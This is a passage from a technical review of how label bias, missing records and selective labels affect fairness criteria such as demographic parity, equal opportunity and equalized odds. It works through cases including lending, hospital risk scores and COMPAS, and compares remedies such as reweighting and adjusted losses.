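The table gives the slope of a line fitted to the violation as the bias increases. A slope of 0.1 means the violation grows by one percentage point for every additional 10% of labels flipped.

| Criterion | Adult: disadvantaged positives flipped | German: disadvantaged positives flipped | Adult: advantaged negatives flipped | German: advantaged negatives flipped |
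|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | −0.015 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.544 | 0.007 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.187 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.131 | 0.575 | 0.166 |

Demographic parity is almost flat in all four columns, as it should be when nobody's features change. Even with both kinds of flip at once, its slopes are 0.004 and 0.027. Equal opportunity is nearly flat in the first two columns, as it should be. Its slope of 0.068 on the German data could be due to sampling error, because that dataset has only 1,000 people and each flip leaves fewer recorded positives from which to measure the rate.

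The sizes of the other slopes follow from Sharma and Deshpande's formula for measured rates, in which distortion depends on the share of recorded labels that are false. In Adult, 11% of women have a positive label. Flipping half of those labels to negative makes 6% of the women's recorded negatives false, so a criterion that depends on negatives is only mildly affected. About 64% of the under-30s in the German data are good credit risks. Flipping half of those labels makes 47% of the group's recorded negatives false, so equalized odds deteriorates more than twice as fast there as in Adult.

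The contrast between the datasets reverses when labels are flipped in the advantaged group. About 69% of the men in Adult are negative, and relabelling a fifth of those negatives as positive makes 31% of the men's recorded positives false. Older people with bad credit are only 15% of the German data, against 44% for older people with good credit, so the same share of flips makes fewer than 7% of that group's recorded positives false. Equal opportunity therefore fails badly in Adult and hardly changes in the German data. Liao and Naghizadeh add that the German true positive rates started at 92% and 85%, which left them little room to rise.

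An engineer can do this calculation before choosing a criterion, using a rough base rate for each group and a guess at how many labels are wrong. The result may show that a theoretically unsound criterion would do little harm in that case.

At some levels of bias, the constrained classifiers were more accurate on the clean test records than the unconstrained one. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that a constraint acts as regularization, meaning that it keeps the classifier from fitting the training data too closely. Blum and Stangl's explanation, that the constraint excludes a classifier that has learned the false labels, seems better. Adding training records reduces overfitting but doesn't correct a classifier that has learned false labels.

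Liao and Naghizadeh also simulated faulty scores in an invented population of 100,000 people, 20% of them in Group B. In the training data, they lowered the average score of only Group B's qualified members. Consistent with their theory, equal false positive rates still held, but demographic parity and equal opportunity did not. This bias affected the firm's payoff more under equal opportunity than under demographic parity, the reverse of what happens with flipped labels.

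### A constraint that raised a lender's payoff

The clearest example of a constraint whose benefits make up for its drawbacks comes from credit scores. FICO is a US company whose scores run from 300 to 850, and its data gives the probability of repayment at each score for white and Black borrowers. In this data, 12% of the borrowers are Black, and the repayment rates are 76% for white borrowers and 34% for Black borrowers. Liao and Naghizadeh treated the probabilities as correct, then lowered those for Black borrowers by a growing fraction to simulate a lender recording some repaid loans as defaults.

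In these experiments, a default costs the lender ten times what a repaid loan earns. A lender with no fairness constraint therefore accepts only people whose chance of repaying is above 10/11, or about 91%. This high threshold makes its decisions extremely sensitive to wrong labels. Once more than about 9% of the Black borrowers' repayments are recorded as defaults, even a borrower who is certain to repay has a recorded chance below the threshold, and the lender rejects every Black applicant. All of the fairness constraints prevented this.

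The lender's total payoff fell as the bias grew under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. These constraints link the two groups' cut-offs, so false records about Black borrowers also made the lender stricter with white borrowers, who are 88% of its market. The cut-offs rose less under equal opportunity than under demographic parity, which agrees with the result that equal opportunity is less sensitive to mislabelling when few members of Group B are qualified.

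The payoff rose only under equal false positive rates, and with heavily biased data it could exceed the unconstrained lender's payoff. The increase came from two errors partly cancelling, not from the constraint correcting the labels. With sound data, equalizing false positive rates had forced the lender to accept Black applicants who were too risky to be profitable. The false labels raised the cut-off for Black applicants back towards the profitable level, and the gain outweighed the loss from white borrowers.

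As the payoff rose, the gap in false positive rates that the constraint was meant to limit grew from under one percentage point on sound data to about four. A lender that judged the constraint by its payoff would have missed this growing violation. Equalized odds, however, looked sound on this data because its main restriction was the requirement of equal true positive rates, which mislabelling does not affect. The Adult and German results show that this is not typical.

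### The same constraint with different training methods

A criterion can look bad because a program enforces it badly. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) compared nine methods on Adult, German credit, COMPAS, a bank's marketing records and a synthetic data set. They made 100 versions of each data set by removing between 0% and 90% of Group B's positives and of its negatives, in every combination. They made ten more versions by mislabelling up to 90% of Group B's positives. They ran each experiment five times and tested on the original data.

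Many of the methods became less fair and less accurate as the bias grew. Some ended up worse on both measures than plain logistic regression, which held up reasonably well and was often fairer than methods designed for fairness. The results of three methods barely changed: two that reweight the training records, and exponentiated gradient, which Sharma and colleagues ran with an equalized odds constraint.

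Exponentiated gradient trains an ordinary classifier repeatedly, reweighting the records after each round so that the next classifier does better on whichever part of the constraint is most violated. It ends with a collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. Grid search uses the same mathematics, but it tries a fixed list of weightings and keeps a single classifier. It was very unstable in these experiments. Because the two methods are so closely related, the contrast suggests that the instability comes from how grid search solves the problem. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness might help when data is biased, which agrees with a later proof that randomized fair classifiers withstand small corruptions better than deterministic ones.

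Akpinar and colleagues also used grid search, but the solver probably does not explain most of their poor results with small samples. Their post-processing method, which does not use grid search, gave results very similar to those from grid search at all three sample sizes in the population that met the theorem's assumptions. The solver, the shared intercept, or both may explain the drop to 42% agreement under unequal base rates. Separating their effects would require rerunning that experiment with exponentiated gradient.

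The prejudice remover, a program that implicitly aims for demographic parity (equal acceptance rates), did so badly on COMPAS that its results fell outside the plots. Its average gap in acceptance rates was also large, whereas exponentiated gradient often had one of the smallest gaps even though its constraint was equalized odds. The prejudice remover's poor results reflect faults in the program rather than in demographic parity. Sample size also played a part, since the post-processing method for equalized odds kept the groups' rates steady on every data set except German credit, the smallest.

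The stability of exponentiated gradient under label bias is compatible with the proof that any mislabelling makes equalized odds exclude h*. Sharma and colleagues measured how much a classifier's error and unfairness changed as bias grew, and a classifier can be stable without being the best one. For example, a classifier that rejects everybody is perfectly stable. The distortion is also small in some of their data. In Adult, mislabelling 90% of the women's positives means that only about 10% of the women recorded as negatives are really positives. In COMPAS, about half of the Black defendants have the favourable label, and mislabelling half of those means that roughly 31% of the recorded negatives are really positives. But classifiers on that data are right only about two thirds of the time, so their true and false positive rates are only about 30 points apart, and the measured false positive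 rate is off by about 10 points. Better features would widen the gap between the two rates, so the same labels would distort the measured rate more.

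## Tests against a second, better label

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose at random whose labels to change, so the errors had the form that the proofs assume. To find out what real errors do, researchers need a rare kind of data that has two labels for each person, the biased one that a classifier would normally learn from and a better one to score the classifier against.

### Students' exam results and strangers' guesses

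Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders built a data set of this kind for *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), and Lenders describes it at greater length in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024). They started from public records of 856 high-school students, half of them boys, and used each student's real exam result as the better label. They assumed the results were fair between boys and girls because every student had sat the exam and the two sexes had passed at similar rates.

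The biased label came from volunteers recruited through social media and survey exchanges. Each volunteer saw eight student profiles with a male or female first name and a few facts such as study time and alcohol consumption, then predicted the students' grades and ranked them. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. In each set of eight, Lenders then changed the label of the two lowest-ranked students to "fail" and the label of the two highest-ranked to "pass". The middle four seem to have kept their real results, which would explain why this version has only 24 undeserved passes, compared with 100 when she used the predicted grades directly.

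| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Really passed | 361 | 346 |
| of these, labelled "fail" | 54 (15%) | 105 (30%) |
| Really failed | 67 | 82 |
| of these, labelled "pass" | 17 (25%) | 7 (9%) |
| Real pass rate | 84% | 81% |
| Pass rate in the biased labels | 76% | 58% |

Unlike in Blum and Stangl's model, both groups have wrong labels, with errors in both directions. A perfect predictor of the exam results would still come close to satisfying all three criteria on the biased labels. From the counts in the table, the gap between the sexes would be 2.4 percentage points under equal opportunity, 3.5 under demographic parity, and 6.4 in false positive rates under equalized odds. A five-point tolerance would therefore admit the perfect predictor under equal opportunity and demographic parity.

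Lenders trained classifiers on the biased labels and scored them against held-out students' real results. She tried four interventions. Two, "massaging" and "situation testing", correct the training labels. Situation testing looks for people whose label differs from those of similar people in the other group. The other two, exponentiated gradient and a "meta-fair" algorithm, impose a constraint during training, which she set to demographic parity for both. She did not test equal opportunity or equalized odds.

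Exponentiated gradient and massaging brought the pass rates of boys and girls closer together but lowered accuracy on the real results. Lenders calls this window dressing, because the classifier passed a more equal share of each sex without passing the right students. The meta-fair algorithm had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap in pass rates. Situation testing looked more promising, especially in combination with logistic regression. If she had scored everything on the biased labels, as researchers usually have to, massaging and exponentiated gradient would have looked like successes. (Her account is not entirely consistent. She also writes that the classifier with no intervention came last on both accuracy and fairness, which is hard to square with two interventions that lowered accuracy.)

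The overall pass rate partly explains the disappointing result for demographic parity. The volunteers' rankings lowered the overall rate from 83% to 67%, and they marked down girls as well as boys. Demographic parity equalizes the pass rates of the two sexes but doesn't correct them. Even the best classifier that passed 67% of each sex would be wrong about at least 15% of the students. A rule that passed everybody would satisfy all three criteria and be right 83% of the time on the real results, but only 67% of the time on the biased labels, so training on those labels is unlikely to produce it.

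### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of a bad label comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to pick patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used program, which predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a measure of illness. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year according to Healthcare Dive. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

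Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Even 46.5% may be too low. Chronic illnesses are a better label than costs, but they appear in the data only after a doctor diagnoses them, and patients with poor access to care see doctors less often.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not train the program under a fairness constraint, but we can work out roughly what each criterion would have done if the hospital had checked that criterion using costs as the label.

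Demographic parity would have made matters worse here, although it is the usual fallback when labels are as badly wrong as these were. Black patients were about 12% of the patients in the study but 17.7% of those helped, so they were already getting help at about one and a half times the white rate. Equal rates would have cut their share of those helped to about 12%. Matching help to illness would have required a rate about six times the white one, because serious illness was so much more common among the Black patients.

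Equal opportunity would have required the program to identify the same share of high-cost patients in each group, and the program probably came close to doing so. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which re-analyses the same data, notes that classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. That doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates, but it suggests that there would have been little to correct if the program had been checked against costs.

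An invented example shows how a classifier can pass such a check and still miss many ill patients. Suppose two groups of equal size, one white and one Black, each have 100 seriously ill people. Of these, 90 white patients and 50 Black patients see doctors regularly and run up high costs. The other ill patients have low costs. A classifier that uses data on past visits picks out exactly the 140 high-cost patients. Measured against the cost records, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it identifies 90% of the ill white patients and only 50% of the ill Black patients.

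A better classifier would find all 200. It accepts every high-cost patient, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the cost records too and passes the admissibility test. But it makes 60 recorded errors where the other classifier makes none, so it fails the optimality test and training will not choose it. Equalized odds excludes it because 50 of its apparent false positives are Black patients and only 10 are white.

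This could not happen in Blum and Stangl's model, where mislabelled positives have the same features as correctly labelled ones. In the hospital example, the two differ in their record of past visits. *How to be fair?* says of this case that rebalancing the labels between groups is not enough to undo the bias, because the labels of the right patients have to change.

### Arrests in place of offences

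No better label exists for crime. Courts want to know who will offend again, but their records show only who was arrested again. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* therefore examines how wrong the arrest records would have to be to overturn a finding about fairness.

Suppose a share α of white defendants reoffended without being caught, beyond any such share among black defendants. For simplicity, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell treat black defendants' records as complete and rule out false arrests. They make no assumption about which white defendants are the hidden reoffenders. The true error rate depends on these reoffenders' risk scores, which may all have been high or all low, and these two extremes give bounds on it.

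In the COMPAS data, setting α to 12% makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. About 39% of the white defendants were rearrested, and with that figure the bounds come to:

| White defendants | Measured on arrests | True rate if the hidden reoffenders are a random sample | True rate under any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk among those who reoffend | 52% | 52% | 40% to 63% |
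| Flagged as high-risk among those who don't | 23% | 16% | 4% to 29% |

For black defendants, the corresponding rates were 72% and 45%. Both lie outside the ranges in the last column, so at this level of label error COMPAS violates equal opportunity and equalized odds whoever the hidden reoffenders are. The size of the violation is much less certain. Fogliato and colleagues also prove that the two gaps cannot both be smaller than measured. The gap in true positive rates is smaller only if COMPAS flagged more than 52% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false positive rates only if it flagged fewer than 23%. They think the hidden reoffenders probably had lower scores than the ones the police caught, which would make the gap in true positive rates wider than measured.

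The same bounds show that an equal opportunity constraint guarantees little without the assumption that errors are random. If an engineer adjusted the tool to flag 60% of rearrested defendants in both groups, the true rate for white defendants would be exactly 60% with random errors, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 46% to 69%.

Findings about calibration are much easier to overturn. Calibration requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration on arrests, but it would fail if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended unnoticed. Even if at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could have gone unnoticed, 30 unnoticed white reoffenders would be enough. Label error can also make an apparent bias disappear. A tool that Fogliato and colleagues built from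 Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but the finding would disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had gone unnoticed.

### Outcomes visible only for accepted people

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Such outcomes, called selective labels, can make a fairness criterion look satisfied when it is badly violated.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove this for a lender that checks equal opportunity only on the people it has accepted. The lender accepted everyone in that sample, so the measured true positive and false positive rates are always 100% in both groups. The measured gaps are therefore zero whatever the lender does, and both equal opportunity and equalized odds appear to be satisfied. The study leaves out demographic parity because checking it doesn't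 require outcomes.

They simulated a lender whose applicants' credit scores rise after they repay and fall after they default, and compared several learning programs by the true gap in true positive rates:

| Learning program | True gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 38 |
| Three existing programs with a constraint, checked on accepted people | 30 to 41 |
| One of these three, given the hidden outcomes | 5 |
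| Valdrighi and colleagues' own method | 3 |

When the program checked the constraint on accepted people, it had almost no effect because there was never a measured gap to reduce. The simulation tests fairness, not recovery of h*, and fairness cost the lender much of its profit. From a starting balance of 1,000, the unconstrained lender averaged about 1,625 and the new method 1,246.

An obvious repair is to predict the missing outcomes. The measured true positive rate in each group then equals

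true rate × (real share of good borrowers) / (share after filling in predictions).

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay, and the bank accepts 40 of Group A's good borrowers and 20 of Group B's. The true acceptance rates for good borrowers are 80% and 40%. If a model predicts that ten rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, that number is correct for Group A but 20 too low for Group B. The measured rates are then 40/50 and 20/30, a gap of about 13 points instead of 40. Valdrighi and colleagues address this by also training the lender to accept some applicants it would otherwise refuse, which gives the model more outcomes from people like those the lender rejects. Their guarantee holds only if every kind of applicant the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance in the past.

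Selective labels also cause trouble for an engineer who trains a new classifier on an earlier lender's files. Suppose two groups are identical and the best cut-off for both is a credit score of 650, but the earlier lender required 600 from Group A and 700 from Group B. Everyone from Group B in the files scores above 650, so h* accepts all of that group's recorded good borrowers, but it rejects those from Group A with scores between 600 and 650. Measured on the files, h* therefore appears to favour Group B, and exact equal opportunity excludes it. To satisfy the criterion, training must either lower Group A's cut-off to 600 or raise Group B's above the 700 that the earlier lender required.

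This is a form of missing data. Unlike under-representation bias in Blum and Stangl's model, it depends on features, because the score determines who is missing. Valdrighi and colleagues cite an audit that found selection bias, the broader category that includes this problem, in 85% of the benchmark data sets used in fairness research.

### Whether real errors look random

The student data contradicts the assumption that labelling errors are random within a group. Of the 105 boys who passed the exam but have a "fail" label, 66 are among the 184 boys who studied less than two hours. Even if all 184 passed, the error rate among those who passed is at least 36%. Among boys who studied more, it is at most 24%. The gap is wider for girls, with an error rate of at least 32% among those who studied less and at most 10% among those who studied more.

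The volunteers seem to have marked down a type of student, and more boys than girls fit the type. Among students with very high alcohol consumption, 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys received an undeserved "fail". The overall difference between the sexes arises partly because there were 148 such boys and only 43 such girls. A constraint that compares boys with girls is poorly suited to correcting this kind of error because it treats the girls' labels as the standard. Sex itself did matter for some students. In a pilot study, Lenders showed volunteers the same eight profiles with the sex swapped, and some of the profiles got lower grades as boys.

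These volunteers had never seen the exam papers, so they had little to base their judgments on except stereotypes about study habits and drinking. A teacher marking a real paper would probably rely less on stereotypes, and teachers' errors might be more random. A hiring manager reading a short résumé is closer to the volunteers' position.

Errors in arrest records also vary with the type of offence and the place. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that unequal policing has little effect on arrests for violent crime but a large effect on arrests for drug offences, where white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs but less than half as likely to be arrested for it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a Seattle study in which concentrating police in certain areas led to more arrests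 of Black people than of white people for delivering drugs. Another study it cites measured drivers' actual speeds from the movement of their mobile phones and found that police still issued speeding tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods.

Such errors do the most harm when they change the order in which a classifier ranks people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe how arrest records can do this. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested in future, so a classifier trained on arrests ranks the two in the wrong order. Leaving neighbourhood out of the features makes the classifier worse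 at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. An engineer with only the arrest records would see only the drop in accuracy.

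## Correcting the data instead of constraining the classifier

A fairness constraint leaves the biased records unchanged and limits which classifiers training may choose. An engineer can instead change the weight of each record, or the penalty for misclassifying it, so that training without a constraint produces the right classifier. These corrections can succeed where equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity all fail, but the engineer has to know more about how the data is biased.

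### Weighting the records

If the only bias is that some of Group B's positives are missing, each remaining positive represents 1/β_POS original ones, so Blum and Stangl multiply the penalty for rejecting it by 1/β_POS. In the hiring files, two thirds of the positives are missing, so the weight is 3. Among the people h* accepts in Group B, the 200 remaining positives count as the original 600, against 300 negatives. Among those it rejects, 100 positives count as 300, against 600 negatives. The weighted error is then an unbiased estimate of the true error, and training without a fairness constraint returns h* given enough data, regardless of the noise level or the size of Group B.

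The engineer can calculate the weight from the label rates. Both groups have the same base rate in this model, so Group B's ratio of positives to negatives should match Group A's. In the hiring files, Group A has 900 positives and 900 negatives, while Group B has 300 positives and 900 negatives, so Group B's positives need a weight of 3.

Mislabelling is harder to undo, because the mislabelled positives are still in the files as negatives. Blum and Stangl again weight Group B's recorded positives until the two groups' ratios match, which requires the factor

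Z = [1 − q(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − q)],

where q is the base rate. With a third of the positives mislabelled and q = 1/2, Z is 2. Among the people h* accepts, the weighted count is 800 positives to 500 negatives, and among those it rejects it is 400 to 700. These are not the original numbers, but the majority is right on both sides, and plain training needs nothing more.

The general proof must show that Z is large enough to restore the positive majority where h* accepts, and small enough to preserve the negative majority where h* rejects. With Z written out, each requirement compares two quantities that change linearly with ν, so it is enough to check ν = 0 and ν = 1. At ν = 0, both requirements reduce to η < 1/2. At ν = 1, they become η < q and η < 1 − q, which hold because the base rate q is an average of η and 1 − η. Reweighting therefore recovers h* as long as some of Group B's positives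 keep their correct labels.

Unlike the conditions for equal opportunity, this result doesn't depend on r. In the earlier example, where 90% of Group B's positives are mislabelled and the classifier constrained by equal opportunity rejects everybody, reweighting returns h*. However, reweighting needs a large sample, because only one in twenty of Group B's records still has a positive label, and with a weight of 19 those few count for as much as all the others.

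### Two biases that cancel in the label rates

Blum and Stangl's own counterexample combines missing negatives with mislabelled positives. It has no label noise, p = 1/4, ν = 1/2, β_POS = 1 and β_NEG = 1/3. Of 1,200 people in Group B, 300 are positive and 900 negative. Two thirds of the negatives disappear, leaving 300, and half of the positives become negatives on paper:

| Group B | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
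|---|---|---|
| h* accepts | 150 | 150 |
| h* rejects | 0 | 300 |

A quarter of Group B's 600 records are positive, the same share as in Group A. Because the label rates match, Z is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Plain training can then return either h* or a classifier that rejects all of Group B, since each makes 150 errors.

With slightly more mislabelling, reweighting selects the wrong rule. At ν = 0.6, 120 positives keep their label and Z is 4/3, so among the people h* should accept, the weighted positives come to 160 against 180 negatives. Any weight above 1.5 would have worked, but we can't tell that from the label rates, because they give only one equation, which is enough to find one unknown bias but not three. Equal opportunity doesn't require knowing any of the three biases, and it recovers h* here as long as Group B is less than five sixths of the population.

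### Equal label rates and equal acceptance rates

Reweighting of this kind makes favourable labels equally common across groups in the data. It is easy to confuse with demographic parity, which requires the classifier to make favourable decisions at the same rate for each group. Equal label rates do not guarantee equal decision rates, even when the groups have the same base rate.

Suppose half of Group A is positive and the features predict exactly which half. In Group B, 40% of people have an 80% chance of being positive and the other 60% have a 30% chance, so the base rate is also one half. The best classifier, h*, accepts 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B. Demographic parity rules out h* even when the data are unbiased, because these acceptance rates differ. If some of Group B's positives then go missing from the data, giving the remaining positives more weight until the two groups' label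 rates match restores the original proportions, and training without a fairness constraint returns h*.

### Why calibration makes missing positives worse

For a yes-or-no classifier, calibration requires that the share of positives among accepted people be the same in each group, and likewise among rejected people. If nobody in a group is accepted, or nobody is rejected, Blum and Stangl treat that half of the requirement as met.

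The classifier h* is calibrated on the true population. But in the hiring files with missing positives, 2/3 of the people it accepts in Group A are positive, compared with 2/5 in Group B. Blum and Stangl prove that h* fails the calibration test whenever any of Group B's positives are missing, even if plain training would have returned h*.

Requiring calibration can substantially reduce accuracy. With η = 0.2, p = 1/2 and half of Group B's positives missing, plain training returns h*, which is right 80% of the time. To satisfy calibration on the same records, the classifier has to accept weaker candidates from Group A, which lowers the share of positives among those accepted, and reject good candidates from Group B, which raises the share among those rejected. Even with the smallest possible loss, this reduces accuracy to 71.4% in both groups.

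In the hiring files, plain training already rejects all of Group B. The only classifiers that satisfy calibration accept everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other. Training under this constraint produces the one that accepts Group A. With groups of equal size, accuracy falls from 58% under plain training to 50%.

Blum and Stangl state this second result for every case in which missing positives make plain training fail (β_POS < η/(1 − η)), but their proof requires the stricter condition β_POS < [η/(1 − η)]². Between the two limits, the result still holds when p = 1/2, as in the hiring files, but it can fail for other values of p. With η = 0.2, p = 0.7 and β_POS = 0.2, a classifier can reject all of Group B and about a third of Group A and still be calibrated. It is right about 78% of the time in Group A, compared with 62% for a classifier that accepts everyone there.

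### Learning the weights by trial

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, find the weights without a separate formula for each bias. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion and that a biased but otherwise careful labeller departed from them as little as possible. They measure the departure by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another.

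For demographic parity, this assumption implies that the bias multiplied the odds of a positive label by a constant factor within each group. Weighting the positives and negatives in the right proportion cancels the factor. Their algorithm finds that proportion in a loop:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights on all records.
2. Measure how far each group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate.
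3. If a group's rate is too low, raise the weight of its positives and lower the weight of its negatives.
4. Retrain, and repeat.

With the right weights on the training examples, training on the biased labels is provably equivalent to training on the true labels with a different distribution of features. This difference matters little if the classifier is flexible.

Jiang and Nachum describe the problem as label bias, but a constant factor on the odds indicates missing examples, as noted earlier. If half the positives are mislabelled instead, the odds for someone with an 80% chance of being positive fall from 4 to 2/3, a factor of 6, while the odds for someone with a 20% chance fall from 1/4 to 1/9, a factor of 2.25. No single weight reverses both changes exactly, although one may still put each person's predicted probability on the right side of one half, as Z does.

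On the Adult income data, the algorithm reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while test error rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. A method that adds the constraint to the training loss as a penalty left a violation of 0.020 and an error of 20.5%. But the test used the recorded labels, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the algorithm recovers the true ones.

In a test on handwritten digits, Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then set each method a target of predicting "2" for 10% of images, the correct rate. Plain training scored 88.2% against the true labels, the penalty method 94.1% and reweighting 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for training on true labels. However, the engineer had to supply the correct rate, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for good borrowers in Group B.

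### Correcting the loss and the constraint

Wang and colleagues still use a fairness constraint, but they adjust both the constraint and the training loss for each group's labelling errors. They warn that imposing fairness on biased data without accounting for these errors can do at least as much harm as good.

If half of Group B's positives are recorded as negative, each recorded positive stands for two true positives, one of them mislabelled. An adjusted loss accounts for this by assigning 2 to rejecting a recorded positive and −1 to accepting one. The −1 cancels the loss of 1 for accepting the mislabelled counterpart. In the earlier example with η = 0.2, the people h* accepts in Group B include 200 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives. Accepting them all gives a loss of 300 − 200 = 100, and rejecting them all gives 2 × 200 = 400. These totals equal the number of errors each decision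 would make on the true labels.

As long as no negatives have a positive label, the engineer can adjust the constraint by rearranging the earlier formula for measured false positive rates, in which w is the share of Group B's recorded negatives who are really positive:

true false positive rate = (measured false positive rate − w × true positive rate) / (1 − w).

In the same example, w is 1/3 and the measured rate of h* is 40%, so the formula gives (0.4 − 0.267)/0.667 = 20%. This matches the rate in Group A, so equalized odds no longer excludes h*. With 3,000 people in Group A and 1,000 in Group B, training under the adjusted constraint would return h* and raise accuracy from 72.5% to 80%.

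Both adjustments need an estimate of the error rate, but a poor estimate matters less for the adjusted loss used without a constraint. In this population, that loss leads to h* for any assumed ν between 20% and 80%. With an exact constraint, setting w to 1/4 makes the false positive rate of h* in Group B appear to be 27%, so the constraint excludes h* again.

### Describing the bias in a program

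*ProbLog4Fairness* generalizes the adjusted loss. The engineer writes down how the bias arose as a short program in ProbLog, a logic language whose rules can have probabilities. One rule might state that 10% of applicants from a poor neighbourhood who can repay are refused anyway. A neural network predicts each person's true label, the program converts that prediction into a predicted record, and training compares the predicted record with the actual one. After training, the engineer discards the program and keeps the network. Similar rules can describe mismeasured features.

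The method allows for real differences between groups. In simulations with such differences, it removed only the part of the gap that came from bias, while the competing fairness methods removed all of it. With a true bias probability of 0.3, accuracy was highest when the method assumed 0.3 and only slightly lower when it assumed nearby values.

On the student records with both volunteers' guesses and exam results, the method had a better F1 score against the exam results than its competitors, which included a demographic parity constraint but not an equal opportunity one. It scored lower than a network trained on the exam results themselves. A program that ruled out undeserved passes did better than the full version, possibly because only 149 students had failed, too few to estimate how often volunteers mistakenly passed such students. On celebrity photographs, training on cleaned labels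 for "mouth slightly open" improved F1 by 10.18% over training on the original labels, and the method achieved part of that gain. It did much better when the program tied the labelling errors to three other attributes, such as smiling and blurriness, than when it used one.

The probabilities must come from a source other than the biased records, because several combinations of true chances and error rates fit the same records, and a network trained to learn both could learn any of these combinations. *ProbLog4Fairness* calculates that estimating one error rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 184 people from the group whose true label is known to be positive.

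### Using clean records to choose the rest

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a small clean data set without describing the bias. The method learns a weight for every training record along with the classifier, favouring records that agree with the clean set. It does this separately for each group and pulls the results towards a common centre, so that the larger group doesn't dominate.

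The paper tested three versions on face photographs, with the subject's gender as the label, after corrupting the labels at two levels. The table compares plain training with the version based on Wasserstein distance. The gap is the paper's equal opportunity measure, in percentage points.

| Data and bias level | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, data selection | Gap, plain | Gap, data selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
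| UTKFace, 0.2 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| UTKFace, 0.4 | 77.0% | 78.7% | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| LFW-A, 0.2 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| LFW-A, 0.4 | 82.1% | 85.9% | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| FairFace, 0.2 | 71.6% | 71.8% | 19.8 | 16.5 |
| FairFace, 0.4 | 65.6% | 66.2% | 40.2 | 35.0 |

Only LFW-A, which is heavily biased, shows a large improvement. On UTKFace the gap widened slightly, which doesn't fit the claim of consistently better fairness. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

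When no clean set existed, Zhang and colleagues instead used predictions from CLIP, a model already trained on other images. Accuracy on heavily biased LFW-A was then 84.7%, still higher than with plain training. This substitute is reasonable for faces, but no comparable model exists for predicting which rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, and one trained on past lending decisions might reproduce the bias in those decisions.

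### What each remedy has to assume

Equal opportunity doesn't require knowing how many positives are missing or mislabelled, but it does require h* to have the same true positive rate in both groups. Reweighting by label rates assumes equal base rates and a single, known kind of bias. It often works even when the base rates differ, because the weight only has to make the correct label the majority label. The table gives accuracy on the true population for some earlier examples, all with groups of equal size.

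| Population and bias | Plain training | Equal opportunity | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, 90% of Group B's positives mislabelled | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Base rates of 50% and 38%, sound data | 80% | 76.8% | 80% |
| Base rates of 50% and 38%, half of Group B's positives mislabelled | 71% | 76.8% | 80% |
| Errors only among borderline résumés | 70% | 68.2% | 70% |
| Missing negatives and 60% of positives mislabelled (p = 1/4, no noise) | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

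The second and third rows depend on the gap around one half in Blum and Stangl's model. In a population with people at every level of risk, matching label rates when the true base rates are 50% and 38% would lower Group B's cut-off from 50% to 38% even on sound data, and the bank would make loans that are more likely than not to default. Even with the gap, matching does harm if the base rates differ enough. If η is 0.2 and h* accepts 90% of Group A and 10% of Group B, the weight is about 8, and the trained classifier accepts everyone in Group B, although only 26% of them are positive.

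An engineer with clean labels for a random sample of Group B can avoid relying on either kind of equality. They can use part of the sample to estimate the error rates for an adjusted loss and another part to test the resulting classifier. If a classifier is 80% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 200 such people has a standard error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish h* from a rule that rejects everyone and is right half the time, whichever remedy produced the classifier.
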